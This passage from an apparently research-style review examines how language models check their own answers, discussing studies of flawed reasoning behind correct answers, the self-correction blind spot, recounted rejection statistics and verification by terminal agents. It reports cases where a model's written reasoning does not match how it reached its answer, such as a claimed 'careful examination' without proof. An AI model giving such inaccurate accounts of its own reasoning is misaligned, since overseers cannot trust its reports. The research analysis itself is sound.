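If the model writes the correct inference and accepts the false claim anyway, it may be applying too low a threshold for accepting claims, or it may be failing to use what it inferred. Karim and colleagues found a simple case of the second problem. Qwen2.5-3B had to report a value from earlier in its prompt, and got 0 of 400 questions right when about 1,000 tokens of filler followed the value. It got 399 right when the prompt repeated the value near the question. A similar test here would restate the inference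 about nationality just before the verdict.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, January 2026) reported that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters came with flawed reasoning. The questions covered maths, science and multi-step factual problems. Three language-model judges gave each reasoning step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

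Advani calls these traces fundamentally flawed, but a trace can fail the threshold without containing a fatal error. A two-step trace with one half-flawed step averages 0.75 and fails, while a ten-step trace with one fatal error averages 0.9 and passes. The share of flawed traces was highest for factual questions, at 68%. Of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest share, perhaps because it wrote longer traces with more room for mistakes.

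In Advani's opening example, a model asked for 15% of 80 writes that it multiplied 80 by 0.2 and got 12. The answer is right, but 80 times 0.2 is 16, so 12 can't have come from the written calculation. The model may have reached the answer another way and produced a poor explanation for it, so a faulty trace doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

Correct answers become weaker evidence of sound reasoning as problems get harder. In the maths experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23, even though the models had trained only on valid traces. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations contained no arithmetic or formatting errors, so a reader would have to compare them with the problem to find the fault.

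Stronger models have made similar leaps. On a problem from the Putnam, a university maths competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one example, claimed a "careful examination of the constraints", and gave the correct general answer without proving it. When Arcuschin and colleagues reran problems with confirmed shortcuts like this, 65% of the new attempts also contained one, compared with 18.8% in general.

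In claim verification, a model could reject the false claim about the trial only because the claim leaves out the rule on earlier therapy. Its accuracy score would be the same as if it had found the hidden error. To check, researchers could add the therapy rule to the claim without changing the part about ethnic background. If the model now accepts the claim, its original rejection did not depend on nationality.

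## Applying the tests when a model checks its own answers

When a language model checks its own solution to a problem, it has no trial report or table to compare the solution with, and it may already have failed at the inference it needs for the check. Liu and colleagues tested whether the pattern they had found with scientific claims also appears here.

GPT-4o-mini answered 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 200 AIME problems. It then received each problem with the solution it had written and accepted or rejected that solution under the baseline, open-world or closed-world prompt. GPT-5-mini judged whether each verdict was right and whether each rejection of a wrong solution identified the actual error.

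Rejections of wrong solutions were most likely to have a valid reason under the closed-world prompt and least likely under the open-world prompt. Liu and colleagues conclude that stricter checking increases the number of rejections and improves the reasoning behind them. They also see the same order of prompts as a sign that salient-constraint checking is a general tendency.

### Recounting the rejections

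They count both rejections of correct answers and rejections of wrong answers for a wrong reason as "false positives", but their other figures let us separate the two. On GPQA, the closed-world prompt produced 94 false positives. GPT-4o-mini rejected 88 wrong answers under this prompt and gave a valid reason for 24, so 64 of the false positives were wrong answers rejected for a wrong reason. The other 30 were correct answers. The table below, which is not in the paper, gives the results of the same subtraction for each prompt.

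| Prompt | Wrong answers rejected (of 129) | With a valid reason | With a wrong reason | Correct answers rejected (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world | 68 | 14 | 54 | 27 |
| Baseline | 75 | 19 | 56 | 26 |
| Closed-world | 88 | 24 | 64 | 30 |

The model rejected only four more correct answers under the strict condition than under the baseline, although Liu and colleagues cite the 94 false positives as evidence that strictness makes it reject correct solutions. On AIME, 8 of the 101 closed-world false positives were correct answers. GPT-4o-mini had solved 27 of those 200 problems (13.5%), well below the 25–35% accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for both sets.

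The share of rejections with a valid reason rose from 19 of 75 (25.3%) to 24 of 88 (27.3%). The standard error of that difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.253 \times 0.747}{75} + \frac{0.273 \times 0.727}{88}} \approx 0.069$$

so the rise is 2 percentage points with a 95% margin of about 13.5. On AIME it is 3.4 points with a margin of about 11. This calculation treats the two sets of rejections as independent, although many of the same answers appear in both. The true margin may therefore be smaller, but on GPQA it would have to be about seven times smaller for the rise to stand out. The results do not show that the closed-world prompt improved the quality of the reasons.

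The closed-world prompt may still have helped the model find more errors. Valid rejections rose by 5 on GPQA and 8 on AIME, a net gain of 13 out of the same 302 wrong answers. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the prompt added 13 valid rejections and lost none, but the gain would be unremarkable if it added 40 and lost 27. Liu and colleagues could settle this by comparing the verdicts problem by problem.

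They also report a higher F1 score under the closed-world prompt, but a model can raise this version of F1 by rejecting more answers. Suppose GPT-4o-mini had rejected every GPQA answer, right or wrong, and given valid reasons for wrong answers as often as it did in its baseline rejections. Its F1 would have been 0.283, higher than the 0.262 it scored under the closed-world prompt. The same is true on AIME (0.363 against 0.347).

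The prompts seem mainly to have moved the acceptance threshold. On AIME, $d'$ stays between 1.18 and 1.23 under all three prompts. On GPQA it ranges from 0.34 to 0.64, with a margin of error of nearly 0.4 on each value. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for Gemini on scientific claims, and the cause is equally uncertain in both cases.

### Checking by solving the problem again

About three quarters of GPT-4o-mini's rejections of wrong answers gave a wrong reason. A likely explanation is that the model solved the problem itself and compared final answers, as judging models often did in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 15 models judged one another's solutions on 12 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct solutions contained a mistake in its own solution.

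A model that checks its own work by solving the problem again will reject a wrong answer, correctly but for the wrong reason, whenever its second attempt gives a different wrong answer. On problems the model cannot solve, the check only measures whether two attempts agree. For example, on a question with three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct solution. If it picks between the two wrong options at random, it also accepts half of the wrong solutions, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

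Wrong reasons matter more when a model then revises its answer. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly counted 17 circles through sets of three points. A reviewing model objected that some circles must coincide, and the first model changed its answer to 7.

Other ways of checking may work better. *SVSR* (2026) reports that models that check an answer by deriving it again are biased towards confirming it. Looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts but lower overall accuracy. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), recall was 59% when models first planned specific questions about their solution, compared with 55% when they didn't. Specificity did not fall, so the planning seems to have made the checks slightly better, not just stricter.

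How well a model catches errors also depends heavily on which model made them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong maths solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before judging showed the same pattern. Stronger models make fewer obvious slips, and their wrong solutions tend to be consistent from start to finish. These errors resemble compositionally infeasible claims, in which most of the details a checker can easily verify are true.

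A model that can solve a problem may still be poor at checking solutions to it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest maths problems, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models to solve problems did not bring a matching improvement in judging their own solutions. So a model that misses an error in a solution to a problem it can solve may have taken a shortcut, or it may be poor at checking.

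### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the best evidence that models fail to use an ability they have. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In the simplest case, the wrong answer was that 1 + 1 equals 3. The model corrected this answer when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

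Let $P_{\text{own}}$ and $P_{\text{user}}$ be the model's chances of reaching the right final answer in the two cases. Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{user}}}$$

A value of 0 means the placement makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own reply. Across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3%. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct, averaged over the models.

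| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School maths, inserted errors | Harder maths, errors by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Its own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| The user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

For these errors, a strategy choice is a much better explanation than a reasoning bottleneck. "Wait" signals that something may be wrong but not what. The models also had to reach the right answer, which is harder than switching a verdict from "accept" to "reject", although switching would be enough for the roughly half of the trivial questions that have only two possible answers. Tsui's test contains only wrong answers, however, so it does not show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a right one.

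It is less clear why the error's position matters. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning without noticing the error. Tsui acknowledges that the design changes the speaker and the position in the conversation together. Steering gives some evidence that the speaker matters. When Tsui pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards those it had when the error came from the user, its accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A push of equal size in a random direction left it at 1.9%.

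Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, most of them not about maths, made its blind spot 76% smaller. Part of the reduction came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where its accuracy on school maths fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. But most of it came from the model correcting more errors in its own reply, where accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

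The result was very different for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui showed three small models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had written them, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of these successes may have been luck, since the models got another try at the problem. Tsui treats the figures as the minimum share of errors that the models could have caught. The remaining failures could come from either a reasoning bottleneck or a strategy choice.

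The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave a valid reason for rejecting 15% of its wrong GPQA answers and 17% of its wrong AIME answers, and these rates are also low. Liu and colleagues asked for a check and supplied the solution as input, so their set-up is closer to Tsui's user-message condition than to the one that produced the blind spot. Tsui also inserted most of the errors into problems that the models can solve, whereas a model's own errors occur mostly in problems that are hard for it.

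### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of errors in its own reply without extended thinking and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" without extended thinking raised the rate to 86.8%. At least for errors of this kind, much of the advantage of extended thinking seems to come from the model starting to check its answer.

A model can check its work often and still miss errors. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that 85–95% of the rechecks in reasoning traces only confirmed earlier steps. Most of those steps may have been right, so the high rate doesn't by itself show bad checking. A more useful measure would be how often rechecking a wrong step finds the error.

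Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* for ten agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. The researchers found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, reran its commands up to that point in a fresh environment, and ran the official tests. This let them compare the agent's own checks with whether the solution worked.

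The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time but detected only 61.4% of the wrong ones, and they repaired 49.4% of those they detected. When their checks found no problem, the solution was correct only about half the time. Luo and colleagues conclude that the weakness is in detecting and repairing errors, not in starting to check. This rules out the simplest strategy failure, not checking at all, but salient-constraint checking remains possible because agents choose their own tests and may test only the most obvious requirement.

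*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found signs of such shallow checking in models that judged debates. Wrong acceptances typically came from too little checking, while wrong rejections came from detailed but faulty arguments. If the same holds for self-checking, the two kinds of mistake would need different remedies. However, the classification relies on the judges' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their verdicts.

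### Separating authorship from difficulty

A model might accept its own errors because it recognises them as its own, or because it would make the same mistake again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, came close to separating these explanations. They gave six open-weight models wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a new conversation and without saying which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six had 2.3 to 8.5 times higher odds of accepting an error when it was their own. At those odds, a model that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

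A label such as "your answer" can't explain why the models accepted their own errors, because there was no such label. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. So in this task they mostly seem to accept their errors because they misread the image the same way twice, which looks more like a bottleneck than a strategy choice.

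A different procedure still helped somewhat. Jin and colleagues had the model name one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong acceptances but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave nine models the same wrong claim and changed only its stated source. Models openly rejected the claim more often when it was attributed to an outside source, but their final answers did not become more accurate, because they had often reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Counting only open corrections would therefore overstate models' blind spot for their own errors.

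Researchers could make the two lines of work comparable by running both kinds of test on the same model and problems, with these controls:

| Control | What it separates |
|---|---|
| The model's own errors and inserted errors | Hard inferences from unused ability |
| Its own errors and equally subtle ones by another model | Shared mistakes from generally poor checking |
| The solution in the model's reply, in the user's message and in a new conversation | The effect of the speaker from that of a fresh start |
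| A request to check, "Wait", and neither | Failing to start a check from checking badly |
| Correct solutions alongside wrong ones | Better checking from a stricter threshold |
| A new attempt without the old solution | Finding the error from solving the problem again |

Checking an answer in a new conversation can greatly change the verdict. On one research problem in *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, a reviewing model that remembered earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof at seven stages, while a reviewer without that memory rejected it every time. But on another problem, the system's reviewer rejected a proof at every stage even though human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

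The most informative errors would be the model's own mistakes on problems it usually solves. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gets a GPQA question right in 16 of 20 attempts. Its four wrong solutions contain natural errors, like those Liu and colleagues studied, but on a problem within its ability, like most of Tsui's problems. Researchers could ask it to judge those four along with four of its correct solutions, and score both the verdicts and the reasons. If, over many such questions, a neutral cue led the model to identify the errors and accept the correct solutions, it had been able to check its answers but had not been using that ability. If it worked through each step and still missed the errors, the bottleneck would be in checking, because it can solve the problems.
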